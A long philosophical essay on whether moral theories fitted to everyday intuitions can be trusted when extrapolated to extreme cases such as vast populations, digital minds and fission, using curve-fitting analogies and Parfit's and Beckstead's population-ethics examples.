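# Applying moral theories to cases far outside ordinary experience

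## How moral theories are fitted to familiar cases

Normative ethics is the part of moral philosophy that looks for general answers about what people ought to do and which outcomes are better than others. Its theories range from a single rule, such as the utilitarian rule to bring about as much well-being as possible, to long lists of separate duties. Nobody can directly observe whether such a theory is true, so philosophers mostly test it against case intuitions, which are judgements about particular situations that seem right before anyone applies a theory. One example is the judgement that a doctor may not kill a healthy patient to give organs to five sick ones. A fitted theory is one that someone has chosen largely because it matches such judgements.

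People form and test most of their intuitions about moral cases in dealings with relatives, neighbours, colleagues and strangers, involving numbers they can picture and periods shorter than a lifetime. This limited set of situations is the familiar range. Philosophers also apply theories fitted to these intuitions to populations of many trillions, minds that run on computers and people who divide in two. Applying a fitted theory outside the familiar range is extrapolation, and its reliability depends a good deal on how the theory is fitted.

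### Principles and judgements

Suppose someone on the way to a trivial appointment with a friend comes upon a serious accident and could help the victims. In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher Ross (1930) thought it clear that this person would be justified in breaking the promise to meet the friend. If so, the principle that one must never break a promise, which Ross attributed to Kant, is too strict. An obvious replacement is the principle that one should always do whatever produces the most good, which Ross attributed to his contemporaries G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall. This principle gives the right answer about the accident.

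Ross then changed the figures so that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, and all other effects would be equal. The replacement principle now requires breaking the promise, but Ross could not believe that so small a gain would release anyone from it. A defender can answer that the other effects are never equal, since every broken promise weakens the trust that commerce and much else depend on. Ross replied that one can always raise the second figure until it just outweighs the lost trust. He also described two men dying alone together, one of whom has promised the other something, so that no wider trust is at stake. His own theory lists several duties, including keeping promises, repaying services, relieving distress and avoiding injury to others. Each duty counts for something, but the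 others may outweigh it, and he offered no general rule for weighing them.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the name reflective equilibrium to this method of moving back and forth between principles and judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as adjusting the two to each other until they agree, and calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Either the principle or the judgement can be revised. Ross kept his judgement about the 1,001 units and rejected the principle, but a convinced utilitarian can keep the principle and decide that the judgement was a mistake. Rawls wanted people to begin from considered judgements, those they make when they are informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. In the narrow form, they then look for principles that match these judgements with only small corrections. The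 wide form also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background knowledge from psychology or economics, and it allows any judgement to change.

Extrapolation is part of the method of reflective equilibrium from the start. Rawls wanted principles that extend people's judgements as well as explain them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for a principle that applies to questions on which a person had no earlier judgements, such as the ethics of generative AI. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the principles to a grammar that describes a speaker's competence. The comparison is apt because a grammar based on sentences a speaker accepts can also be used to judge sentences the speaker has never met. But a speaker can usually tell whether a new sentence sounds right, whereas a person may have no intuition about a new moral case, or one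 that deserves little trust.

### Theories as curves

Two careful people can start from similar intuitions about cases and still settle on different principles. In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Hanson (2002) explained this by treating reflective equilibrium as the result of something like curve fitting. A scientist fits a curve to measured pairs of inputs and outputs in order to estimate the output for inputs nobody has measured. The measurements contain errors, either random or in one direction, from sources such as a faulty scale or a biased experimenter, so the scientist must decide how closely the curve should follow them. In ethics, the description of a case is the input, the intuitive verdict is the measured output, and the theory is the curve. Errors come from self-interest, custom and anything else that pulls intuitions away from the correct judgement. Two people who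 expect different amounts of error, or who found different theories plausible beforehand, will fit different theories to the same intuitions.

An invented example illustrates the choice. The true output always equals the input, but someone measuring it at inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 misreads the last output as 4. The curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6 passes exactly through all four points. The least-squares line, y = 1.3x − 0.2, misses every point, but never by more than 0.4. The curve overfits because it matches the known cases so closely that it reproduces the error in them. A flat line at the average value would underfit because it is too simple to capture the upward trend.

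"Never break a promise" underfits in the same way, because it ignores the accident. In *Morality and function fitting*, Sandberg (2012) illustrated overfitting with an imagined moral system flexible enough to match every intuition it is given. Such a system might permit drinking tea and drinking coffee, yet treat mixing them as being as bad as murder, because its judgments have to swing wildly between the cases to match each one.

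Kant held that one must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means. This principle does not distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also defended the superiority of husbands over wives. In *Moral Overfitting*, the philosopher Audrey Powers treats this combination as an overfitted model, in which a modeller adds a parameter to a general principle so that it matches what people nearby regard as normal. Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way. The added parameter causes further errors, because the amended principle also implies that unequal incomes and inequality in public life are acceptable. Powers sees a similar risk in the literature on the trolley problem, the puzzle of when one may divert or stop a runaway trolley to save five people if doing so kills one. Philosophers keep inventing cases and amending their principles to fit them, and the index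 of one book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under the trolley problem.

It is harder to say which amendments are bad, since good ones can also complicate a simple rule. The exception for accidents does, and hardly anyone thinks the rule was better without it. Powers points out that nobody can check a judgement about trolleys against the moral facts the way a weather forecaster can check a forecast against the sky. Scientists often hold back some of their data, fit the curve to the rest and then see how well it predicts the data they held back. Powers doubts that ethicists could easily do the same, since it is unclear which judgements to hold back or whether there are enough good ones to spare. Even if they tried, the judgements they held back would also be human intuitions and might share the errors of the others.

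### Where the comparison came from

Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful people the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. The statistical version of this idea began in bioethics. After being invited to a small conference of bioethicists, Hanson posted a draft of his paper to the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology (*Engaging Bioethics*, 2001). His argument was limited to intuitions about health care, which he said are especially prone to error because they evolved partly as a way of showing loyalty to allies.

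Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, widened the comparison in a January 2012 post to another Extropian list. He described a moral system as a function from situations or actions to verdicts, borrowed the term "overfitting" from machine learning, and asked what such a function does outside everyday life. He foresaw three outcomes, all uncomfortable. A year later, Beckstead's doctoral dissertation at Rutgers, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), credited Hanson with the idea and made it the basis of a method for normative ethics as a whole. Powers claims that nobody had yet spelled out the overfitting worry for normative ethics, which overlooks Sandberg and Beckstead. But Powers examines in more depth than either how an overfitted theory fails and which cases philosophers should allow to count.

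Beckstead treats intuitions as data and argues that people should adjust their confidence in moral theories by the same rules that govern confidence in scientific ones. He considers the objection that moral philosophy, unlike science, proceeds by thought alone. He replies that mathematics does too, and that errors there affect the evidence in the same way as errors in experiments. His example is someone who cannot prove that every differentiable function is continuous (roughly, that a curve with a definite slope everywhere has no breaks) and has only a test for continuity that is wrong one time in five. If the errors are independent, getting about eighty positive results from a hundred tests of one function makes it nearly certain that the function is continuous. If the test is always wrong about the same sorts of function, repeating it adds almost nothing.

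This is a good answer to that objection, but it assumes that there is a true value from which intuitions can depart. Rawls was willing to call reflective equilibrium a kind of psychology that presupposes no objective moral truths. On that reading, "error" would have to mean something else, perhaps a departure from what the same person would judge after full reflection. Powers assumes moral realism, the view that some moral facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, but only for simplicity, and thinks the argument may hold without it.

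### Between the points and beyond them

Interpolation uses a curve to estimate values between known points, and extrapolation uses it to estimate values past the last one. In the invented example, the true output at an input of 2.5 is 2.5. The overfitted curve gives about 2.8 and the straight line about 3.05, so either is accurate enough for rough purposes. At an input of 10, the straight line gives 12.8, but the overfitted curve gives 130, which is too high by 120. A misreading of one unit, which made little difference between the measurements, caused this error.

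People interpolate between moral cases every day. Someone who knows what to do when a trivial promise conflicts with a serious accident, and when a solemn promise conflicts with a small inconvenience, can usually work out something sensible for the cases in between. Hanson's proposal for health care also used interpolation. He suggested setting aside the suspect medical intuitions, fitting principles to more trustworthy intuitions about other parts of life, and applying those principles to medicine. Interpolation isn't possible when the question concerns a trillion people, because there are no familiar cases beyond it.

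Extrapolating a moral theory can go wrong even in cases close to ordinary experience. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average well-being, and Beckstead suggests that it attracts people because it seems to capture the idea that quality matters more than quantity. People who find that idea appealing are mostly picturing people who are well off. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered people who are badly off. Suppose that ten people live in torment at a level of −100, and that one could add ninety more at −90. The average rises from −100 to −91, so the theory implies that the larger population is better. The mistake is easy to see here because people are sure, before they consult any theory, that adding miserable lives makes things worse. In cases further from ordinary life, they may have no such firm judgement to check the theory against.

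The familiar range has no sharp boundary. Beckstead's curves have many dimensions, one for each consideration that might matter, such as total well-being, equality or the number of people. A case can be ordinary in each of these respects and still combine them in a way nobody has encountered. Whether a case lies between known cases also depends on which features one thinks are relevant, and the theories partly disagree about that.

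Cases can also be unfamiliar in scale, in the kind of being affected, or in structure. Scale covers numbers, durations and probabilities. Beckstead gives an example that is unfamiliar only in scale. He asks readers to imagine that humanity survives another thousand years and that people's lives go well, and then to say how good a further thousand such years would be, and a further thousand after that. One can hold that each period adds the same value, or that later periods add less and less, perhaps with a ceiling on their total value.

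A digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on a computer, is an unfamiliar kind of being, assumed here for argument's sake to be conscious or to matter morally in some other way. People learned what is wrong with breaking promises from dealing with other humans, who feel let down, remember it and trust less afterwards. If a digital mind has only some of these features, one must decide which of them made promise-breaking wrong before judging whether it is wrong to break a promise to that mind. Human cases give little help with this because the features nearly always occurred together.

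Structure concerns what can happen to persons, for instance whether they can be copied, merged or paused. Suppose a woman borrows £100 from a friend, promises to repay it, and then undergoes fission, becoming two persons who each continue from her past and remember the promise. The rule that whoever made a promise must keep it assumes that exactly one such person exists. Powers compares an input of the wrong format to a triple given to an equation that accepts pairs of numbers. Two debtors in place of one are that sort of input. A single case can be strange in all these respects at once, as a million paused copies of a digital mind would be.

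The question about extrapolation can now take an exact form. A theory T matches people's judgements J about familiar cases, and T implies a verdict V about an unfamiliar one. How much does the match support V? Hanson and Beckstead both reason in Bayesian terms, in which confidence in a theory depends on its prior (how plausible it was before anyone counted J) and on its likelihood (how probable J would be if the theory were true, given the errors one expects in intuitions). For T and a rival theory R that does not imply V,

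P(T | J) / P(R | J) = [P(J | T) / P(J | R)] × [P(T) / P(R)].

If T and R match the familiar judgements equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and J does not change the prior odds between them. For example, a rule on which each of the woman's two successors owes the friend £100 agrees with a rule on which each owes £50 in every case where one borrower remains one person. Even a thousand sound judgements about ordinary debts therefore cannot favour one rule over the other.

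## What a fitted principle does beyond the cases it was fitted to

Sandberg gave an example of how a fitted principle can go wrong outside its range. Suppose the numbers 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 are outputs measured at inputs 1 to 6. A polynomial, which is a sum of powers of x with fixed multipliers, can pass through all six points if its highest power is x⁵. It gives 33 at an input of 7, 162 at 8 and 1,282 at 10. It is unreliable even between the points, giving 2.75 at an input of 1.5 although no measured output is above 2.

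The least-squares line for the same points is roughly y = 1.2 + 0.086x. It misses every point by 0.3 to 0.6, but it stays close to the measured outputs for some distance outside the range. The table compares the two with the rule that odd inputs give 1 and even inputs give 2.

| Input | Fifth-degree polynomial | Least-squares line | Alternating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 8 | 162 | 1.9 | 2 |
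| 10 | 1,282 | 2.06 | 2 |
| 100 | about 1.1 billion | 9.8 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10²⁹ | about 86,000 | 2 |

If the alternating rule is the true one, the line would pass a test at 10 but be wildly wrong at a million. Any non-constant polynomial eventually rises or falls past every limit. (Sandberg wrote that it must go to positive infinity in at least one direction, which is slightly inaccurate, because −x² goes to negative infinity in both.) A moral principle that values a population in proportion to its number of happy people is a straight line of this kind, so the value it assigns has no upper limit as that number grows.

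Statisticians have a formula for how uncertain a fitted line becomes as one moves along it. The standard error is roughly how much the height of the line at an input x₀ would vary if somebody repeated all the measurements with fresh random errors:

standard error at x₀ = s × √(1/n + (x₀ − mean)² / Sxx).

Here s is the typical size of the errors, n is the number of points, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the inputs from their mean. For inputs 1 to 6, the mean is 3.5 and Sxx is 17.5. If s is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.20 at the centre of the data and about 11.5 at an input of 100, where the fitted line's value is only 9.8. Six points with errors of that size are not enough to tell whether the true line rises or falls.

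The formula also leaves out the largest risk, because it assumes the true relation is a straight line. Suppose the relation bends very slightly, by an extra 0.01(x − 3.5)². Between inputs 1 and 6, the bend adds at most 0.06, too little to notice among errors of 0.5. At an input of 100 it adds 93, about eight times the standard error, and at a million it adds ten billion. Detecting the bend from within the original range would take well over a thousand measurements with independent errors. We have many moral intuitions about familiar cases, but many of their errors probably share a cause, so they may not be enough to reveal a similar bend.

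### Sandberg's three outcomes

Sandberg concluded that any attempt to build a moral system with an answer for every case would end in one of three ways. The system may match people's intuitions closely, but only by becoming so complicated that it fails on new kinds of cases. It may match them loosely and give strange verdicts outside everyday life, which he called the typical utilitarian case. Or it may match them loosely and give verdicts there that look reasonable, but he thought they would very likely look reasonable because of present biases, and would therefore be invalid. Someone who dislikes the system's verdicts on extreme cases can prescribe different ones, but that means deciding cases far outside human experience, where he thought intuitions supply only bias.

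The list omits principles that fit closely and also give reasonable verdicts elsewhere. The alternating rule does both. It is simple, matches all six points, and gives only 1 or 2 everywhere else. A polynomial has to be complicated to follow this sequence because it needs a high degree to turn four times, but other kinds of function can be simple. Ethics may not contain anything like the alternating rule. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) looked for a theory that would give acceptable verdicts on every choice affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. He called it Theory X and did not find it.

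A loosely fitted principle that gives strange verdicts may also be less of a failure, since those verdicts could be true. Sandberg himself says that conflict with tradition and everyday opinion tells us little about whether a moral view is valid. He points out that intuitions also fail badly in mathematics and quantum mechanics, and wonders how weird a true morality might be.

He judges reasonable-looking extrapolations too harshly. If a philosopher puts a ceiling on the value of future populations because the figures without one look absurd, the sensible verdicts that follow are no evidence for the ceiling, because the philosopher chose it to produce them. But sometimes nobody has adjusted the principle to produce the verdict. Someone may hold that pain matters equally whoever feels it, because this fits what they believe about neighbours and strangers. The principle implies that torture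 in the year 12,000 will be as bad as torture now. That verdict looks reasonable, and it gives the principle some support.

Sandberg could answer that the same modern outlook produced both the principle and the feeling that the verdict is reasonable. That would reduce the support without removing it. In an example of Beckstead's, a compass points north on average but may be off by up to 90 degrees either way, so one can find north by watching it for long enough. Someone then reads this compass once and sets a second one to waver around that reading. The second compass is better than nothing, but watching it for longer can only show more exactly where the first was pointing when it was read.

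Refusing to extrapolate has a drawback too, because it leaves new situations undecided. Sandberg gives the example of a believer who looks to the Bible for a verdict on file sharing. He concedes that some questions may be better left unasked, and quotes a Zen story about a man hanging from a branch by his mouth while somebody below asks him a question. The man must either fail the questioner by staying silent or answer and fall to his death.

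### Constraints that do not depend on moral intuitions

Sandberg proposed looking for restrictions on moral theories that don't come from moral intuition. Some would be formal, such as that a theory should be consistent and should require people to practise what they preach and to take the necessary means to their ends. If a theory is a function, it also gives the same verdict whenever the description of the case is the same. Another restriction would be physical. If nobody can have a duty that is impossible to carry out, then it must be possible to compute the theory's verdicts somewhere in the actual universe. He also asked whether a moral theory has to be infinitely differentiable, so that its verdicts change smoothly, without jumps or corners, as the case changes. He did not expect such restrictions to single out one theory, but thought that they could rule out many of the ways a theory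 might behave in cases outside everyday life.

Consistency alone can exclude some principles that look attractive. Parfit considered the idea that an outcome is worse than another if it would be worse for, or bad for, the people who exist in it. Suppose that in one outcome Jack has a life much worse than nothing and Jill never exists, while in the other Jill has such a life and Jack never exists. The first outcome is bad for Jack and good for nobody, so the principle implies that it is worse than the second. By the same reasoning, the second is worse than the first. The principle contradicts itself, so one can reject it without having any intuition about which outcome is worse.

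However, curves are rarely inconsistent. The fifth-degree polynomial and the straight line are both consistent, easy to compute and infinitely differentiable, and the polynomial still gives 1,282 at an input of 10.

Physics can also limit the range of cases a theory needs to cover. In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) say that economists' assumption that more is better is correct only locally. More blueberries are better, for example, until their volume becomes absurd. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 100,000 years, it would end up 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size. Light takes about that long to cross the Milky Way, so humanity would still have only one galaxy's resources. In Sandberg and Manheim's example, even if the galaxy's entire mass were turned into people, about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them, each producing as much every year as the whole world does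 now, the annual rate of return over the period would be only about 0.1 per cent. They also argue that, unless current physics is badly wrong, any decision can affect only a finite amount of value.

An objection in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The upper limit of value*, is that anyone who gives some probability to physics being wrong in a way that allows infinities gets an infinite expected value (the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities). Sandberg and Manheim do not claim that such possibilities should be given zero probability. Even if their limit holds, most of the problem remains, because a straight line keeps rising all the way to 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, and physics cannot determine whether the value of a population should level off long before that.

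### Hell One and Hell Two

A principle can go wrong even if the values it assigns do not grow without limit as populations grow. Average utilitarianism, for example, goes wrong when lives are bad, although under it no population, however large, can be better than one in which everyone has the best possible life.

Parfit imagined two ways the last generation of humans might live. In Hell One, ten innocent people each suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people each suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. Agony per person is less than 0.01 per cent lower in Hell Two, but total agony is almost a million times greater. Average utilitarianism implies that Hell Two is better.

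In the earlier case of ninety people at −90 joining ten at −100, total suffering grows from 1,000 to 9,100 even though the average improves. In general, if m people at level w join n people whose average is A, the average changes by

m(w − A) / (n + m),

which here is 90 × 10 / 100, or 9. Whether this change is positive depends on whether the new lives are above or below the existing average. It makes no difference whether they are worth living.

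Parfit suggests that people may arrive at such a principle by starting with the modest claim that it would be bad if all who lived were worse off than all who would otherwise have lived. Hardly any policy leaves everyone worse off, so this claim covers few real choices, and they "rashly" replace "all" with "on average". The new principle covers far more cases, but nobody has checked it against most of them.

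One possible defence is to ask which hell a person would rather be in. Anyone certain to exist in one of them would choose Hell Two, where they would suffer for one day less. Parfit agrees that this choice would be rational, but denies that it shows Hell Two to be the better outcome, because choosing this way ignores the vast increase in suffering. He also thinks that when we ask how many people there should be, it isn't impartial to assume that we will exist whatever happens.

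Average views still have defenders. In *Sum of Averages*, Grill argues for valuing high average well-being at every future time. Grill's reason is that the number of future people does not seem important as long as the population continues and there are enough people for rich and varied lives. Averaging at each time does not by itself deal with the two hells, because everyone there is alive at the same time.

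### When a counterexample is strong

Beckstead generally thinks that philosophers give up good theories too easily. They may argue that a theory can be no more plausible than its least plausible implication. He accepts this as a point about probability, but adds that the implication's plausibility depends on all the evidence. Suppose an intuition comes from a source that is right 60 per cent of the time. If a theory conflicts with that intuition but matches many other judgements, and no comparable rival does as well, the intuition may well be mistaken. Similar counterexamples add little to the case against the theory, because the intuitions behind them are likely to share any error.

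Beckstead makes an exception for counterexamples that meet three conditions. The theory's implications must be very different from those its authors intended, the case must be very different from the ones they considered when they constructed the theory, and it must be, or closely resemble, an ordinary case about which people have firm opinions. Such a counterexample is often enough reason to reject a theory that works very well elsewhere, and he thinks the two hells case meets all three conditions. Supporters of the average view did not intend to recommend extra misery, had mostly pictured people who were well off, and already believed that adding bad lives makes things worse.

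A case can meet both the second and third conditions, being unfamiliar and ordinary at once, because it can differ from the cases the theory was fitted to and still be familiar to the people judging it. Nobody has experience of ten million people in agony for fifty years, but Parfit also describes a woman who knows that any child she conceives will live only a few years, in pain that nobody can wholly relieve. Hardly anyone needs a theory to see that it would be wrong to conceive this child. Yet if the world's average well-being were even lower than this child's, average utilitarianism would count the birth as a gain. People can therefore detect an extrapolation failure when they can judge part of the unfamiliar case by itself, from ordinary experience.

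Beckstead has seen philosophers reject the utilitarian account of value mainly because they feel that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. Utilitarians who add up harms can foresee and accept that enough headaches would be worse than a death, and nobody has ordinary experience of weighing trillions of headaches against anything. Replacing the headaches with sprained ankles would add little to the objection.

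The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues told 245 Americans that lives with a happiness level below zero were not worth living. Participants then compared a civilization of 1,000 people at −100 with one containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90, −50 or −10. On average, they leaned towards the larger civilization in all three versions. Yet when asked in general terms, the same group judged it bad for unhappy people to come into existence, even if they would be less unhappy than the current average. About a third gave conflicting answers to the two questions. Asking people to think hard rather than follow their gut made no significant difference to the comparisons between unhappy populations.

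Perhaps many people do care about averages, in which case the two hells are weaker evidence than most philosophers suppose. Caviola and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people comparing two populations side by side judge each as a whole and do not ask what the additional lives contribute. Difficulty with the arithmetic may also play a part. In a related experiment, only about a quarter of those asked about unhappy populations could work out the total suffering, but excluding everyone who made mistakes left the pattern of preferences unchanged.

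Side-by-side comparison seems the more likely explanation, because in another of their experiments, where average misery was the same in both populations, participants clearly preferred the smaller one. That would leave the judgement about adding a miserable person firm enough for Beckstead's purposes, provided people notice that it applies. *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* proposes also testing whether people keep their preference between two populations once a third is available and they have learnt what awkward conclusions may follow.

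### Repairs that fail elsewhere

We can detect a failure in a theory without knowing how to correct it. Parfit tried a theory on which a high quality of life always has value, the quantity of happiness in any period has value only up to a limit, and the badness of suffering has no limit. This theory condemns Hell Two. But it also implies what he called the Ridiculous Conclusion, that a sufficiently large population could be worse than ten billion people living as people do now, even if all its members had far better lives. This follows because each of those lives would contain some intense suffering.

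He then tried counting extra suffering as bad only when it occurs in lives not worth living or happens to people who would have existed anyway. Suppose one person in every ten billion has a wretched life and all the others live extremely well. To illustrate his argument with invented figures, let the good features of any century be worth at most 100, a limit reached with ten billion people, and let each wretched life subtract 1. A century with ten billion people is then worth 99, and a thousand such centuries are worth 99,000. If the same people all lived in a single century, spread over many planets, their good features would still be worth only 100, but the thousand wretched lives would subtract 1,000, leaving a total of −900.

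Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion, and could not believe that a difference in timing alone would turn a very good outcome into a very bad one. The two outcomes contain the same number of lives, of the same quality, and differ only in when people live them. One can judge whether timing could matter that much without picturing the astronomical populations or saying how much a trillion lives are worth.

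## Why theories that agree on ordinary cases disagree at the extremes

Evidence underdetermines a choice between theories when it fits several of them equally well. Judgements about ordinary loans, for example, fit both rules for the divided borrower's debt. Ordinary judgements can also fit several whole moral theories equally well. A utilitarian, a believer in strict moral rules and a religious traditionalist will nearly always agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, so none of them can use these judgements as evidence against the other two.

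### Happiness surveys and train lines

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) started from surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 for the worst possible to 10 for the best. Latin American countries rank highest when people say how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries rank highest when people say how meaningful their lives are. Happiness is still a usable concept, since everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family and plenty of free time is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

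Alexander suggests that children learn the word from clear cases like the millionaire and the prisoner. The millionaire has both satisfaction with life and positive emotion, and the prisoner has neither, so these cases do not show which of the two happiness mainly consists in. One child may learn a concept of happiness by which Finland scores 5 and Costa Rica 4, and another child one by which Finland scores 4.5 and Costa Rica 5. Both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean slightly different things by it.

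Alexander thinks that rival moral theories grew out of the same ordinary cases. In his deliberately silly examples, utilitarianism taken far enough implies that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality that we should sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger going no further can take any of them. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. His own intuitions favor following all the lines at once, so he finds both destinations repugnant.

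One reader objected that a person could be disgusted by both destinations only if they had some real moral system that both violate. Another replied that people can have strong immediate reactions even if they have no settled verdict on reflection. The reply seems right, because disgust at a possible future is a sign that it lacks something the person cares about, but there may be no future that satisfies all of their concerns.

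Alexander adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think that ethics is about our own conception of morality, because anyone who believes in moral facts can just do what is actually ethical. But someone who believes in moral facts still has to find out which theory is true, and the judgements that all the theories share don't help with that either.

### Three ways to value a long history

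Beckstead names the three possible answers to his question about how much value further good periods add to a long history. Under Period Independence, the value a good period adds does not, by and large, depend on what happens in other periods. Under a Diminishing Value Model, further periods eventually add less and less, but their total value can grow without limit. A Capped Model puts an upper limit on that total.

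Simple formulas can show how closely the three views may agree at first. Suppose that every life is equally good and that ten billion people live in each century. Let n be the number of lives in the whole of history, and let C be 10¹². The value of history could then be

- n, under Period Independence;
- C × ln(1 + n/C), under one Diminishing Value Model;
- C × (1 − e^(−n/C)), under one Capped Model.

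| Lives | Duration | Period Independence | Diminishing Value | Capped Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 100 years | 10¹⁰ | 0.995 × 10¹⁰ | 0.995 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹² | 10,000 years | 10¹² | 0.69 × 10¹² | 0.63 × 10¹² |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 4.6 × 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 million years | 10¹⁶ | 9.2 × 10¹² | 10¹² |

After one century, the capped value is about 0.5 per cent lower than the value under Period Independence. Nobody's intuitions about the value of a century are that precise. The two curved formulas differ from each other by less than two parts in 100,000. But at 10¹⁶ lives, the value under Period Independence is 10,000 times the capped value.

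Even this understates the disagreement, because people choose by comparing the difference each option would make. Under the Capped Model, one more life adds a value of about e^(−n/C). At the end of the first century this value is 0.99, so people would make nearly the same choices under either theory. After 100 million years it is about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, and someone who accepts the Capped Model would have practically no reason to care whether good lives continued.

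The familiar judgements also don't determine where a ceiling should be. Raising C to 10¹³ brings the capped value even closer to Period Independence in the first century, but makes the longest history in the table worth ten times as much. The familiar judgements can still count against a very low ceiling. If C were 10¹⁰, the first century would be worth 37 per cent less than under Period Independence, and somebody might notice that difference.

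### Arguments for and against a ceiling

Since ordinary judgements do not decide between these views, Beckstead turns to imagined cases. In one, world leaders hire experts to study a system for deflecting asteroids, and decide that it is well worth the cost, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from a now inaccessible region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that a great many of these people lived wonderful lives long ago. If further good lives add less when there have already been many, the system may now be much less important. Beckstead finds it unreasonable for the leaders to change their minds for this reason. He says the same about the discovery of flourishing civilisations 10¹⁰⁰⁰ light years away. Under a Capped Model, altruists might even have good reason to spend time and money finding out how large the universe is.

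Two further objections apply to ceilings in particular. First, suppose our descendants have flourished for 100 trillion years and then learn that they can flourish for another 10⁸⁰. If the ceiling is low enough to matter for any decision we face, those extra years have almost no value, which Beckstead finds very hard to believe. Second, if good lives on a new planet can add no value but miserable ones would still make things worse, even a slight chance of a plague there makes settling it a bad idea.

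The best case for a ceiling on how much value extra people can add starts with a single period. Suppose a policy would double the world's population without harming anyone or damaging the environment, and the new people would live as well as everyone else. Many people think this would do much less than double the value of the period, and some think it would do hardly any good. If extra people now add limited value, it is hard to see why the same wouldn't be true of extra people later. A ceiling that applies only within periods can also imply, strangely, that it is better to delay a child's birth until fewer people are alive, even if the delay makes the child's life worse and benefits nobody.

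If settling one last planet would let civilisation last another billion years, doing so seems more important when civilisation has already lasted a billion years than when it has lasted 100 trillion. A ceiling on value also explains this common reaction, and it avoids some of the reckless gambles that theories without a ceiling recommend.

Beckstead accepts that time and space should probably count alike, but thinks people can do this by valuing simultaneous lives more instead of valuing later ones less. He is more certain that a second billion years of civilisation would matter greatly than he is about the population policy. He suspects that people react differently to the two last planets because they tend to think in proportions. In an experiment he cites, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving the same number in a camp of 250,000. He admits that confirming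 this explanation would take more tests.

Supporters of a ceiling could let it rise with humanity's potential, so that the extra 10⁸⁰ years would count for a great deal. But then the value of a history would depend on options nobody took. A civilisation that lasted 100 trillion years would have had a better history if it could not have lasted longer. Beckstead adapts his model from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who compares it to gymnastics, where a brilliant routine on one apparatus can add only so many points to the overall score. Temkin himself rejects using the model to limit the value of additional future generations.

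The asteroid case is the most persuasive of these arguments because part of it resembles ordinary life. A couple deciding whether to have a child do not ask how many happy people lived in the Bronze Age. But the case shows only that the distant past should not affect the decision, so someone could still apply the ceiling to what happens from now on. Beckstead replies that restricting a theory like this creates other problems. For example, if only events we can influence count, a world with happiness within our reach and vast suffering beyond it ranks above a world with a little suffering within our reach and vast happiness beyond it. Period Independence is somewhat better supported, but almost entirely by judgements about cases that nobody has experienced.

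### How much protection a correlation gives

Supporters of two theories can disagree about which option is best while still thinking highly of each other's favourite. Alexander took his title from *Why the tails come apart*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which Lewis (2014) asked why the tennis players with the fastest serves are not the very best players, and why the richest people are not the cleverest. In Lewis's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Suppose that ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are three above. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average.) The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above,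 for a total of 6. Although being cleverer always helps, the richest person probably comes from the larger group.

Choosing the best option according to one moral theory can mean only a small loss according to another. Suppose two theories score a large set of options, and the scores are jointly normal, which means roughly that a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud, densest in the middle. If the correlation is ρ, an option x standard deviations above average on the first theory will on average be ρx standard deviations above average on the second. With a correlation of 0.9 and a million options, the first theory's best option is about 4.86 standard deviations above average on that theory, and about 0.9 × 4.86, or 4.4, on the second. The second theory's own best option would be at about 4.86, so its supporters lose about a tenth. Only about six of the million options would suit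 them better.

Lewis draws a similarly mild conclusion. The charity that looks best on a good measure probably isn't the very best one, but it is usually still the best bet, because nobody knows which of the others is better. If moral theories were related in this way, their disagreements at the extremes would not matter much. Alexander doubts that they are. People with an excellent grip still have fairly strong arms, but a religious believer would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable rather than second best.

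A loss that severe can happen in two ways. One is that the scores have heavy tails, meaning that a few options score far higher than they would under a normal distribution. Suppose that each option's score on a theory is the sum of a shared part, the same for both theories, and a private part. The shared part is normal with a variance of 0.9. The private part is 100 for one option in 100,000 and zero for the others, independently for each theory, which gives it a variance of 0.1. The correlation between the theories is still 0.9. Among a million options, about ten have a private score of 100 on the first theory, and the best of these ten scores about 101.5 on that theory but only about 1.5 on the second. The second theory's own best option also scores about 101.5 on it, so choosing the first theory's best option loses more than 98 per cent of the score available on the second.

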